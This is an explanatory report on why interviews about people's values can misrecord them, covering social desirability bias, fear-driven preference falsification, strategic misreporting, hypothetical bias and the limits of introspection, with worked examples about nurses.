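# Insincerity and bias in interviews about people's values

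## What does an interview about values try to measure?

In an interview about values, a researcher asks a person what they consider important and why, and records the answers. Interviews and questionnaires are both forms of value elicitation, meaning procedures for getting people to state or reveal their values. Social scientists have used both for decades, and AI developers have now adopted them. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 papers that reported public surveys about AI, and describes companies that let such surveys shape their technology policies. Some developers also interview people, sometimes with a language model asking the questions.

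Suppose a researcher who studies hospital safety asks a nurse what matters most to her at work. The nurse says, "Honesty. I would never hide a mistake." When the researcher asks for an example, the nurse describes a dosing error she reported last spring. An analyst later files the passage under "honesty".

The record could mislead in several ways. The nurse may hide mistakes and not want a safety researcher to know it. She may sincerely think of herself as honest and be wrong about how much honesty matters to her when she has to give something up for it. She may never have weighed honesty against anything until she was asked. The nod may have encouraged her to say more of the same, and the analyst may have mistaken a story about fear of punishment for one about honesty. She might also have said "kindness" on another day, when she was less tired.

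### Values and their neighbours

In this report, a value is something a person considers worth upholding or pursuing for its own sake and uses to judge options. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society quotes the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, who in 1951 described a value as a conception of the desirable, "explicit or implicit", that influences how people choose among the means and ends of action. Implicit values matter to interviewers because people may be unable to state them.

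The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz wrote *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) to advise the European Social Survey. It describes values as beliefs that are bound up with feeling, refer to desirable goals, apply across situations and serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides what they do, so an interview has to find out how they rank them. Almost anyone will agree that honesty is good, so a researcher learns very little from a bare "yes, I value honesty". Nurses differ in what they would give up for honesty, such as a colleague's friendship or a promotion.

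Preferences, attitudes, norms and behaviour are all narrower than values. A preference ranks one option above another and may rest on taste alone, as when the nurse prefers night shifts. An attitude is a judgement for or against a particular thing, such as the hospital's new system for reporting errors. Voas (2014), in *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes*, complains that research on social attitudes no longer distinguishes such judgements from personal tastes. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow ("on this ward we report every error"), and people can follow it without caring about it. Behaviour is what a person actually does, such as whether the nurse reports a mistake that nobody else saw.

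It is risky to infer a value from any of these, because different values can lead to the same choice or act. In Schwartz's example, a survey respondent who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as a goal for their country is probably tolerant and open-minded, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. Answers also depend on circumstances. One widely used set of four such goals sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "postmaterialists", who put freedom and self-expression first. When researchers replaced the goal "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each group changed substantially, and the direction depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the bigger problem at the time. It is very unlikely that the change in wording had changed people's deep values.

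### Kinds of interview, and why researchers use them

Interviews differ mainly in how much the researcher fixes beforehand. In a structured interview, everyone gets the same questions in the same words and order but may answer however they like. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a guide of five to ten questions or topics, according to the open textbook chapter *Interviewing*. The interviewer adapts the wording to the conversation and adds follow-up questions, called probes, to get the interviewee to explain or add detail. An in-depth interview is a long, open conversation, usually lasting one to two hours, and its direction depends largely on what the interviewee says. Most researchers use a guide for in-depth interviews too, and those done without one are called unstructured interviews.

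Nobody can observe thoughts, feelings or the meanings people attach to things, so researchers have to ask about them. This is the usual argument for interviewing, but it also supports using questionnaires. Interviews in particular let people explain themselves "in their own words", as Knott, Summers and colleagues (2022) put it in *Interviews in the social sciences*. The respondent who picked freedom of speech can tell an interviewer why. A questionnaire with fixed answers doesn't record the reason, and Tahaei and colleagues warn that its built-in simplification can lose nuances that matter in practice.

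Moral values may be the hardest to measure with direct questions. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that ethical convictions about the environment fit badly with the emotionally neutral, direct question-and-answer format of surveys. When Satterfield gave people stories and images to respond to instead, they voiced a broader range of values that had nothing to do with cost or usefulness. Her finding favours open conversation over a fixed questionnaire, but interviewers who simply read out direct questions may run into the same problem.

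Questionnaires have advantages over interviews. In Schwartz's own questionnaire, respondents read short portraits of people ("It is important to him to be rich") and rate how much each person resembles them. Schwartz estimates that the 21-item version takes five or six minutes. It allows comparison between countries, and respondents aren't told that the topic is values, whereas an interviewer who asks what someone values reveals the topic.

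### A simple model of the error

The ways in which the nurse's record could mislead fit into one line:

recorded value = held value + interviewee's shading + interviewer's influence + analyst's influence + random noise

The held value is how much something such as honesty really matters to the interviewee. Shading is whatever the interviewee adds to or takes away from that when answering, knowingly or not. The interviewer's influence comes from who the interviewer is and what they do, including which probes they choose and when they nod. The analyst's influence comes from turning the interviewee's words into a category or a score. Random noise is anything that affects the answer in no consistent direction, such as tiredness, a misheard word or whichever anecdote came to mind first.

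The important distinction is between two kinds of error, bias and variance. Bias shifts the average by pushing most answers the same way, while variance scatters answers around the average. According to the chapter *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a single method of asking can cause both variance, by confusing the respondent, and bias, by hinting at the "correct" response.

An example with invented numbers shows why the division matters. Suppose an analyst scores each transcript from 0 to 10 for how much weight the interviewee gives honesty, and the true average among nurses is 6.0. Interviewees shade their answers upward by 1.0 on average, the interviewer's manner adds another 0.5, and the analyst, who is a little sceptical, takes off 0.3. The total bias is 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, so the study's expected average is 7.2. Individual scores scatter around 7.2 with a standard deviation of 2, partly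 because nurses differ and partly from noise. With *n* independent interviews, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from 7.2) is 2/√*n*. Its typical distance from the true average is √(1.2² + 4/*n*).

| Interviews | Standard error | Range holding 95% of such averages | Typical distance from the true 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 5.2 to 9.2 | 1.56 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 6.4 to 8.0 | 1.26 |
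| 100 | 0.2 | 6.8 to 7.6 | 1.22 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 7.0 to 7.4 | 1.20 |

Going from 25 interviews to 400 cuts the standard error to a quarter but barely reduces the distance from the truth, which can never fall below 1.2. The larger study is worse in one respect, because the researcher can report a narrow range that excludes the right answer, whereas the range from only four interviews is wide enough to include it. Fixing one fault at a time can also make the result more biased. If the team retrains its sceptical analyst, the total bias rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

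How much harm a bias does depends on how the data are used. If nurses and doctors both rate a value one point too high, the difference between the two groups is still correct. If nurses rate it 1.5 points too high and doctors 0.5, the study will show a one-point gap where none exists. Comparisons between one person's values work similarly. Schwartz recommends correcting for the habit of rating everything high or low, for instance by subtracting each respondent's average from their answers. Someone whose true ratings are 7 for honesty and 5 for wealth, but who adds a point to both, will report 8 and 6, and the correction preserves the true gap of two. If she adds the point only to honesty, she will report 8 and 5, and the gap will still be three after her average is subtracted.

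The model is a simplification, and its terms are not really independent. *Interviewing* gives the example of a woman whom people perceive as liberal asking a conservative man about climate change. How much he shades his answer depends on how he sees her, so his shading and her influence are hard to separate. An interviewer's influence can also count as either bias or variance. It is bias if one person conducts every interview, because the influence is constant, but variance if twenty interviewers push answers in different directions, because much of it then averages out.

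### Concealing, not knowing, and having no settled value

Misreporting means giving an answer that differs from what one holds, whether on purpose or not. The shading term does not distinguish deliberate misreporting, or insincerity, from the unintentional kind. The nurse may know that honesty matters little to her and hide this. Or she may not know, and report in good faith a value that matters less to her than she thinks. She may also have had no settled view of how much honesty matters before the interviewer asked. That would undermine the model, because there would be no held value for the record to match.

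In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic illustrates three views of people's values with a baseball joke borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire, who calls pitches as he sees them, represents the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them as well as they can, possibly with bias. The second calls pitches as they are. He represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table, so an interviewer should mainly worry about concealment. The third, who insists that pitches "ain't nothing" until he calls them, represents the view that people commonly construct their values while answering.

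Slovic sides with the last umpire. His best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. People split about evenly when they chose between the bets. But when they gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% put a higher price on the riskier bet, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer one. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they set a price and on the odds when they choose. The two ways of asking produced different preferences, so there is no obvious answer to which bet these people "really" preferred.

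Findings about bets may not apply to moral convictions, since people would be expected to have no firm preference between two bets of equal average worth. A nurse who has thought about honesty for twenty years may have firmer views about it than a gambler has about an unfamiliar wager. Economists did eventually eliminate the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are absent from an interview about values. Construction probably matters most when the question is new to people, and least when they have already had to make such choices in their own lives.

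The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can be useless or harmful for another. A promise of anonymity may help a nurse who is concealing something, but it does nothing for one who is mistaken about herself. Patient probing may help the mistaken nurse notice what she cares about. The same probing may lead someone with no settled view to form one on the spot, and the transcript will look just as convincing.

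### No outside record

Researchers can measure the errors in people's answers to many questions. They can check stated income against tax records and, in some countries, check whether someone voted against official registers. Tahaei and colleagues recount that one British survey put smoking among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another put it at 6%. At least one survey must have gone wrong, and a saliva test could in principle show which. But no register or test shows how much a nurse values honesty, so researchers can't measure the error by comparing the value recorded in an interview with the one the nurse holds.

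The nearest substitute is behaviour. Schwartz concedes that people's reports of their values might be largely lip service, and calls it critical to establish that they relate to what people do. He lists studies from 19 countries and territories in which stated values correlated, as his theory predicted, with voting, choice of university subject, delinquency, religious observance and more. This is good evidence that the answers are more than lip service, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, partly because his list includes intentions as well as acts, and intentions are also self-reported. One behaviour can also express several values. By Schwartz's account, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence together. And a correlation can't reveal an error that everyone makes to the same degree. If every nurse in the example overstated her honesty by one point,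 the link between stated honesty and reported errors would be just as strong as if they had all told the truth.

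## Why do interviewees say what they do not believe?

Suppose most nurses overstate how much honesty matters to them. Some will believe what they say. Those who don't may want the interviewer's approval, fear what would happen if the truth got out, or hope to influence a decision that depends on their answers. "I would never hide a mistake" could come from a nurse who thinks the researcher admires honesty, one who expects her manager to see the transcript, or one who has heard that the hospital will give extra staff to wards that take error reporting seriously. These motives can bias answers in different directions, so a researcher who suspects an answer is inaccurate also needs to know why.

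### Approval

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided it into impression management, which is deliberate, and self-deception, in which speakers believe what they say. A nurse who remembers covering up an error is managing impressions if she denies it so that the researcher will think well of her. A nurse who has persuaded herself that the error was too small to count is deceiving herself, and will sincerely deny hiding mistakes. In *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (2021), Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott trace impression management to the wish for a good reputation and self-deception to the wish for a good opinion of oneself. Only impression management is insincere, and only it should fade when people answer without an audience.

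Paulhus later classified exaggerations by what people exaggerate as well as by whether they know they are doing it. *Socially Desirable Responding*, from Paulhus Lab, describes how people may exaggerate their strength and competence or their goodness towards others, either deliberately or sincerely. A surgeon who knowingly exaggerates her nerve and one who knowingly plays down his rudeness to juniors are both managing impressions, but a questionnaire designed to detect one may miss the other. People interviewed about their moral values probably exaggerate their goodness more than their competence.

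Psychologists have written questionnaires to find out who embellishes. The Marlowe–Crowne scale, from 1960, has 33 statements that people mark true or false. Some describe virtues that hardly anyone has without exception, such as "I'm always willing to admit when I make a mistake." Others describe faults that nearly everyone has, such as sometimes feeling resentful at not getting one's way. People score a point for every virtue they claim and every fault they deny, and researchers read a high score as a sign that someone embellishes to win approval. Paulhus's own questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR), measures his two components separately. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* describes it as 40 statements rated on a seven-point scale. "I am a completely rational person" belongs to the self-deception half, and "Once in a while I laugh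 at a dirty joke" to the impression-management half.

The weakness of these scales is that a nurse who admits every mistake earns the same point as one who falsely claims to. Psychologists have therefore argued for decades about whether high scores reflect a habit of embellishing (style) or better behavior (substance).

Lanz and colleagues tried to settle this by looking at behaviour. They pooled 41 samples, with 8,980 participants in all, in which people had filled in a desirability scale and played an economic game, such as the dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. The argument is that if high scorers are faking, they should give less than their answers suggest, making the correlation between scores and generosity negative, whereas if they really are good people, it should be positive. The correlation was .04, which means that the scores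 accounted for less than 0.2% of the differences in generosity. It was .07 when the money was imaginary and .02 when it was real, which hints that some high scorers are generous mainly when it costs them nothing. Even with real money, though, the correlation was not negative.

Lanz and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the scales. Their result undermines the use of the scales to detect lying, but it doesn't prove their interpretation that the scales measure an even blend of embellishment and real virtue. People can overstate their generosity and still be fairly generous, so fakers need not give less than everyone else. An experiment by Müller and Moshagen, which Lanz and colleagues cite, supports the idea of a blend more directly. People with high impression-management scores showed a larger gap between what they gave in an imaginary dictator game and in a real one, as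 embellishers would, but they were also less likely to cheat in a separate task.

### When the wish for approval changes an answer

Someone who wants approval won't always shade an answer to get it. Rational-choice theorists, who treat answering a question as a choice among options with different payoffs, hold that three conditions must all be present. The person must care about approval, someone must be able to see or hear the answer, and one answer must look clearly more acceptable than another. Stocké, in *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability*, published in 2007, writes the theory as a product:

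incentive to shade = need for approval × visibility of the answer × difference in desirability

The need for approval and the visibility both run from 0 to 1. The difference in desirability runs from −1 to +1, depending on which answer looks better. For example, a nurse whose need for approval is 0.8 sits face to face with an interviewer (visibility 1) and thinks "honesty matters most to me" sounds moderately better than the alternative (0.5). Her incentive is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4. If she types her answer where nobody can see it, visibility and the incentive both fall to 0, whatever her need for approval. If she thinks the listener finds talk of honesty naive, the difference in desirability becomes negative and the theory predicts that she will play honesty down.

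Stocké tested this in home interviews with 150 people in a German city. Respondents first imagined two strangers talking on a train, and rated how embarrassing or pleasant it would be for one of them to voice various opinions about foreigners. After fifty unrelated questions, they answered ten items from the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which measured their need for approval. After another 35 questions, they gave their own opinions about foreigners on ten items, each rated from 1 (most negative) to 7 (most positive). A computer randomly chose whether the interviewer asked these last questions aloud or the respondent typed the answers while the interviewer sat too far away to see them.

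The results followed the theory fairly closely. The table gives the average answers that Stocké's statistical model predicts for people with a strong need for approval.

| Which opinion the respondent thinks is more acceptable | Answering unseen | Answering to the interviewer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about foreigners | 2.6 | 3.2 | +0.6 |
| No difference | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Negative about foreigners | 2.4 | 1.9 | −0.5 |

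Among people with a weak need for approval, the interviewer shifted answers by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, always in the positive direction, whatever these people thought was acceptable.

Some interviewees who shade their answers about foreigners pretend to be more tolerant than they are, and others pretend to be less tolerant. In Stocké's sample, averaged over the ten items, about 43% thought the positive opinion was the more acceptable one, and 37% thought the negative one was. The two groups shaded their answers in opposite directions and largely cancelled each other out, so the interviewer's presence had no significant effect on the overall average. A researcher who compared only the averages would have missed the bias.

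Asking people what sounds embarrassing might have made them self-conscious, so Stocké interviewed another 106 people without the train question, and estimated what they would find acceptable from the ratings of people in the first sample with similar education and occupation. Again, having an interviewer ask the questions moved the answers towards the more acceptable opinion, by 0.4 points when that opinion was positive and 0.5 points when it was negative.

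The study's strongest evidence is on visibility, because respondents were randomly assigned to answer unseen. Need for approval wasn't randomly assigned, so people who score high on it may also differ from others in other ways. Stocké also measured that need with the kind of scale that Lanz and colleagues found uninformative, and had no record of what respondents truly thought, so bias had to be inferred from the pattern of answers. But research on questions with checkable answers supports the same theory. In a study that Stocké cites, researchers compared the number of arrests that people reported with police records, and people's views of how desirable an arrest was predicted both the size and the direction of their errors.

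Among the people who answered in private, those with a strong need for approval were no more likely than others to give the answer they considered acceptable. Of the two causes Paulhus distinguishes, this fits impression management better than self-deception, which should have affected their private answers too.

An ordinary interview about values always meets one of the three conditions, because the interviewee has to tell a person the answer. The nurse usually doesn't know the interviewer, so by Stocké's account she will rely on general social norms to guess what the interviewer approves of. Most people would guess that a hospital researcher approves of honesty. They would find it much harder to guess whether the researcher would rather hear that a nurse puts loyalty to colleagues above the rules or the reverse, so different nurses may adjust their answers in opposite directions.

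### Style and substance in reported values

Values seem especially easy to embellish, because a value is by definition something that people regard as desirable. If people do embellish their values, those who score high on social desirability scales should report more admirable ones. They do, but the correlation has two possible explanations.

*Value priorities and social desirability* (Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues, 1997) compares two explanations for how people who score high on social desirability scales rate their values. If they are merely embellishing, they should rate all values as more important, since every value sounds good, and their ratings should resemble those of the people around them. If their scores reflect a strong need to get on with others, they should favour conformity, security, tradition and benevolence (the welfare of people close to them) over pleasure, excitement,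 independence, achievement and power, which can bring people into conflict with others.

The researchers gave the Marlowe–Crowne scale and a values questionnaire to 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students. Both samples showed the pattern that the substance explanation predicts. There was weak evidence that high scorers rated values in general as more important, and no evidence that they matched their ratings to those of their social environment. *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement* (Danioni and Barni, 2020) reports similar results for impression management among 224 mostly young Italians. Self-deception showed a different pattern, which is a reason not to combine the two into a single score.

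Schwartz and colleagues make a good case that much of the correlation is real, but their test can't rule out selective embellishment. Someone who wants to seem nice will talk up kindness and play down any love of power, which produces nearly the same pattern as actually being nice. *Value priorities and social desirability* predicted that embellishers would copy the priorities of those around them, but what people think sounds good may differ from what their neighbours rate highly.

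*The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* offers a little evidence on whether people embellish their values to make a good impression. Its 73 participants rated their values in a questionnaire and took a computer test that infers values from how quickly people pair words such as "power" with "important". People with higher impression-management scores claimed to care more about benevolence and universalism (the welfare of everyone), and less about power and achievement. Their reaction times showed no such link, as one would expect if they were embellishing the questionnaire. But embellishment should also have made the questionnaire and the reaction times agree less among high scorers than among low ones, and it did not. With only 73 people, a correlation has to reach about .23 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect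 of either kind. It is also unclear whether reaction times measure the same thing as considered answers.

Some consumer researchers, working with two national samples of American adults, treat a correlation between reported values and desirability scores as evidence that the questionnaire works, though it is usually seen as a problem. They argue that people care most about how they appear on the values their culture prizes most, and so should embellish those values most. The amount of embellishment then indicates how important a value is in the culture and how public or private it is. Schwartz and colleagues could accept the correlation but would explain most of it without embellishment. The consumer researchers' argument is more plausible for a society than for a person. When nurses as a group embellish their honesty, it suggests that nurses admire honesty, but it doesn't show how much honesty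 matters to the particular nurse in the interview.

The dispute has a practical consequence, because researchers often "correct" reported values for desirability. They estimate how much the ratings rise with the desirability score, and subtract that amount from each person's rating. Suppose that the desirability scale runs from 0 to 10 with an average of 5, and that each extra point goes with half a point more on honesty. The researcher then takes off half a point for every point above 5. Here are three imaginary nurses:

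| Nurse | Honesty held | Honesty reported | Desirability score | Corrected honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Bea | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Clara | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The correction works for Bea, who embellished her answers to both questionnaires, but not for Anna, who scored 9 on the desirability scale because she really does admit her mistakes and keep her word. Although Anna answered truthfully, she loses two points, and the corrected data no longer show that honesty matters more to her than to the other two. The researcher can't exempt Anna from the correction because nothing in her answers distinguishes her from Bea.

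Stocké makes a similar objection on different grounds. If shading requires all three conditions, most people in most situations aren't shading, and correcting their answers only removes true differences. The correction can even go in the wrong direction. In Stocké's data, people with a stronger need for approval gave more negative opinions about foreigners on average. A researcher who knew only this would have concluded that the need for approval makes people sound hostile, when that need strengthened whichever opinion they thought acceptable.

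### Fear

An interviewer's disapproval is rarely worse than unpleasant, but some interviewees could lose a job, a licence or their freedom if their honest answers reached other people. They may not care what the interviewer thinks of them, and worry only about who else will find out.

This changes which protections matter. Privacy in Stocké's sense means nobody present can see or hear the answer, while anonymity means nobody can trace it to the respondent later. Stocké expects anonymity to matter to a calculating respondent mainly when there could be legal penalties, as with questions about illegal drugs. Similarly, a nurse who concealed a dosing error might trust the interviewer completely and still lie, because the recording will still exist after the interview.

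Interviewees can also fear the people they live with. Stocké describes a telephone survey that asked adolescents about smoking. Some spoke to a live interviewer, while others heard recorded questions and answered by pressing keys, so that nobody in the house could overhear their answers. Those who pressed keys reported more smoking, and the difference was larger among adolescents whose parents strongly disapproved of it.

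The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known account of what happens when a whole population is afraid. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he defines preference falsification as publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one because of social or political pressure. In his account, a speaker weighs three things: the effect of one voice on what society decides, which is usually negligible; the reward or punishment from other people; and the satisfaction of saying what one thinks, or the discomfort of not doing so. People falsify their preferences when the punishment outweighs the discomfort, and some people can bear much more discomfort than others.

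Kuran calls the preferences that people state in public "public opinion" and the ones they actually hold "private opinion". Although the two can converge quickly, they can also differ widely for a long time, because each person's silence adds to the pressure on everyone else. In an invented example, the managers of a ward with ten nurses respond to every error by finding someone to blame, and all ten nurses privately think this is wrong. Each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have done so. For the boldest that number is 0, and for the others it is 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The boldest nurse speaks up, but nobody joins her because everyone else needs at least two colleagues to have spoken first. Public opinion on the ward is therefore nine to one in favour of blame, even though all ten nurses privately oppose it.

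Now suppose that one of the nurses who needed two companions has a bad week and decides that one is enough. She joins the boldest nurse, which makes two critics. The other nurse who was waiting for two then speaks, followed by the one who was waiting for three, and so on until all ten have spoken. Public opinion has reversed, although no nurse changed her mind about blame and only one became slightly braver.

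Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everybody, including many of the people who brought it about. Citizens had hidden their discontent so well that they underestimated one another's. The speed of the collapse fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because some people may have really changed their minds as events unfolded. Asking them afterwards doesn't resolve the matter, because once a government has fallen, its former supporters have good reason to say that they had always opposed it.

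Before the change, an interviewer whom the ward's nurses trusted no more than they trusted one another would have recorded nine supporters of blame and one critic. Interviewing nurses on similar wards wouldn't have helped, since they face the same pressure. One would expect interviewees under such pressure to agree even if nearly all of them were lying, though qualitative researchers often take repeated agreement as a good sign. Some survey methods, such as list experiments, try to avoid this problem by letting people answer without revealing their individual views.

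Kuran adds that long-lasting falsification can change what people privately believe. If nobody criticises the practice of blame, new nurses never hear the case against it and may come to sincerely support what their older colleagues only pretended to support. An interviewer whom the new nurses trusted completely would still hear them defend blame, and would be right to record it as their value.

### Gain

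Interviewees may also misstate their values to influence a decision that depends on their answers. This is called strategic misreporting. A hospital may interview staff before it rewrites its rules, a city may interview residents before it plans a park, and an AI developer may use people's answers to decide how a model should behave. In each case, interviewees who understand how their answers will affect the decision can try to influence it.

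Suppose a hospital asks five staff members how much weight its new rules should give to patients' privacy when it conflicts with quick access to records. They answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and the hospital adopts the average. The five privately want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so if they all tell the truth, the mean is 5. The person who wants 8 says 10 instead, which raises the mean to 5.4. She would have to say 23 to bring it up to 8, so her best answer is the top of the scale.

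The others can do the same. If all five know what their colleagues want and care only about getting the result close to their own wish, the two who want less than 5 will say 0, the two who want more will say 10, and the one who wants 5 can say 5. The mean of the answers is still 5, but only because the original wishes were symmetrical. The standard deviation rises from 2 to about 4.5, so a fairly moderate group looks sharply divided.

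Using the median, or middle answer, removes much of the temptation to exaggerate. When the person who wants 8 says 10, the median of the five answers is still 5. She can move it only by answering below 5, which would pull the result further from what she wants, so her best course is to tell the truth. But the median ignores how far above the middle her answer is, so a sincere 10 counts for no more than a sincere 6. The protection also assumes that each person wants the result to be as close as possible to a single point on one scale. Real interviews cover several values at once, and the person who decides may combine the answers by judgement rather than a fixed rule. Interviewees may then guess that a dramatic story will have more influence than a measured one.

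### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied this motive most closely in contingent valuation surveys, which ask what people would pay for things that have no market price, such as a cleaner river. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) build on a theory they published in 2007 to reject two views of these surveys. Critics say that people can name any sum they like because the questions are hypothetical, while defenders have often assumed that people simply tell the truth.

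In economic theory, respondents' incentives depend first on whether a question is consequential, which means that they think their answers might influence a decision they care about. If it isn't, every answer serves them equally well, and the theory can't predict which one they will give. If it is, the theory predicts that they will use their answers to get what they want, just as they use a vote. Whether this leads them to tell the truth depends on how the question works.

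Respondents do best by answering truthfully in one special case, when a survey asks for a single yes or no to a public project at a stated cost, such as cleaning the river for $50 per household in extra tax. A yes can only raise the chance that the river is cleaned and the household pays, and a no can only lower it, so people should say yes if the clean river is worth more than $50 to them and no otherwise. Carson and Groves admit that the conditions for this result are often difficult to meet and sometimes impossible. The answers also contain little information, since a yes doesn't show whether the river is worth $51 or $500 to the person.

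The result no longer holds when a third option is added. Suppose a resident likes a large park best, the present wasteland second and a small park least. If she thinks few other people want the large park, she may choose the wasteland to prevent the small park from winning. Her answer is sensible, but a researcher who reads it as her sincere first choice will be wrong.

Voluntary payments give people a reason to exaggerate. When a charity asks how much people would donate to save a wood, a generous answer makes a campaign more likely without committing anyone to pay. Once the campaign is running, people can leave the donating to others. Suppose the wood is worth $20 to someone who says she would give $30 and eventually gives $10. A researcher who compares her answer with her donation will find a gap of $20, but only $10 of it is exaggeration. The other $10 arises because she gave less than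 the wood is worth to her.

Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (James Murphy and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same procedure for both kinds of payment. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people who would really have paid $100 said about $135. Many economists had expected a typical ratio of two or three. A minority of comparisons showed ratios far above the median.

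Carson and Groves object to the whole literature, and mention this meta-analysis by name. They argue that in most of the experiments, researchers compared real payments with answers that participants knew would have no effect, and that such comparisons are "completely useless" for judging surveys that feed into real decisions. They prefer evidence from outside the laboratory. A large 1996 meta-analysis by Carson and other colleagues found that contingent valuation gave estimates similar to, and if anything slightly lower than, those that economists infer from behaviour such as what people pay for houses. Polls taken shortly before an election predict the vote well. Surveys overstate how much people will donate, and tend to overstate how many will buy a new product, but these are the cases where the theory predicts exaggeration.

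Their theory explains this mixed record better than the assumption that people always tell the truth or always exaggerate. They are less convincing when they suggest that most real surveys are consequential because nobody would pay for a survey and then ignore it. By their own definition, whether a survey is consequential depends on whether respondents believe that their answers count, and many people who have filled in a staff survey would doubt that theirs did.

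The ratio of 1.35 can't be applied to interviews about values, because people don't pay for honesty in dollars. But the donation case is similar to these interviews. A nurse who says she would give up a promotion rather than hide a mistake doesn't commit herself to anything, and she may like any effect her answer has on the hospital's rules. The researcher could tell her that the interview will change nothing. That would remove her reason to exaggerate to influence the rules, but also a reason to think hard about the question, and the interviewer's good opinion might then be all she could gain from her answer.

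## Can a sincere interviewee report their own values?

Suppose the nurse wants nothing from the interviewer, fears nobody, doesn't mind how the hospital rewrites its rules, and tries to tell the truth. She may still get her own values wrong. One cause is self-deception, which protects her good opinion of herself, but people also misdescribe themselves when their pride isn't involved.

### Explaining a choice

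*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. It claims that when someone asks us why we liked a film or took a job, we pick a plausible cause using theories about behaviour that we share with the people around us, although we feel as if we found the cause by looking inward. The explanation is correct when the theory happens to fit the case.

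In one of their demonstrations, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

The stocking experiment shows that people can miss a cause, but it doesn't show where their explanations come from. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment to find out. Women read a long application file from someone who wanted to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five things: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over her interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the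 participant expected to meet.

Each participant rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, flexible and sympathetic to clients she thought the applicant would be. She then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers calculated the real influence of a detail by comparing the average ratings of participants who had and hadn't come across it. A group of observers who never saw a file guessed how such details would affect their judgement of someone. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

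| Judgement | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Participants were accurate only about their judgements of intelligence, where everybody knows that academic credentials should count. Their reports on the other three judgements were almost unrelated to the real effects, but closely matched the guesses of observers who had not read the file. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same theories about what influences such judgements.

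People can also fail to recognise what influences their moral behaviour. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when there were more bystanders. Participants persistently denied that the bystanders had influenced them, and people who had only heard the experiments described also denied that the bystanders had influenced the participants. A nurse might ignore a call bell because three colleagues also heard it, then sincerely tell an interviewer that she values patients' independence.

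Critics have attacked both the evidence and the inference. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) accuses them of reviewing earlier research selectively, and argues that their data could reflect demand characteristics, cues from which participants guess what the researchers expect and adjust to it. It also objects to the comparison with observers, because the two groups would agree anyway if participants could see their own reasons and observers had good theories. That could explain the result for intelligence, but it doesn't easily explain the other three rows, where both groups were wrong in the same way. Other critics reanalysed the data on the job applicant and reported clear evidence that participants did have some access to their mental processes. They suggested that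 researchers should ask when people have such access instead of whether they have it, which seems right for interviewers too.

### Causes and reasons

Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right about causes, an interview about values is mostly about people's reasons and what matters to them. When the nurse reported her dosing error, one cause may have been that her manager was on the ward that day. Her reason, the consideration she thinks counted in favour of reporting it, was that the patient could have come to harm. She can know her reason without knowing every cause, and she can know that harm to patients matters to her without knowing how it came to matter.

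Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does, and suggest that this is why people wrongly believe they can observe their mental processes as well. On this view, "What mattered to you in that decision?" is a safer question than "What made you do it?" The common probe "Why is honesty important to you?" is ambiguous. The nurse may answer with a justification, which she is well placed to give, or with a story about how her strict grandmother shaped her, which may be no more accurate than a stranger's guess.

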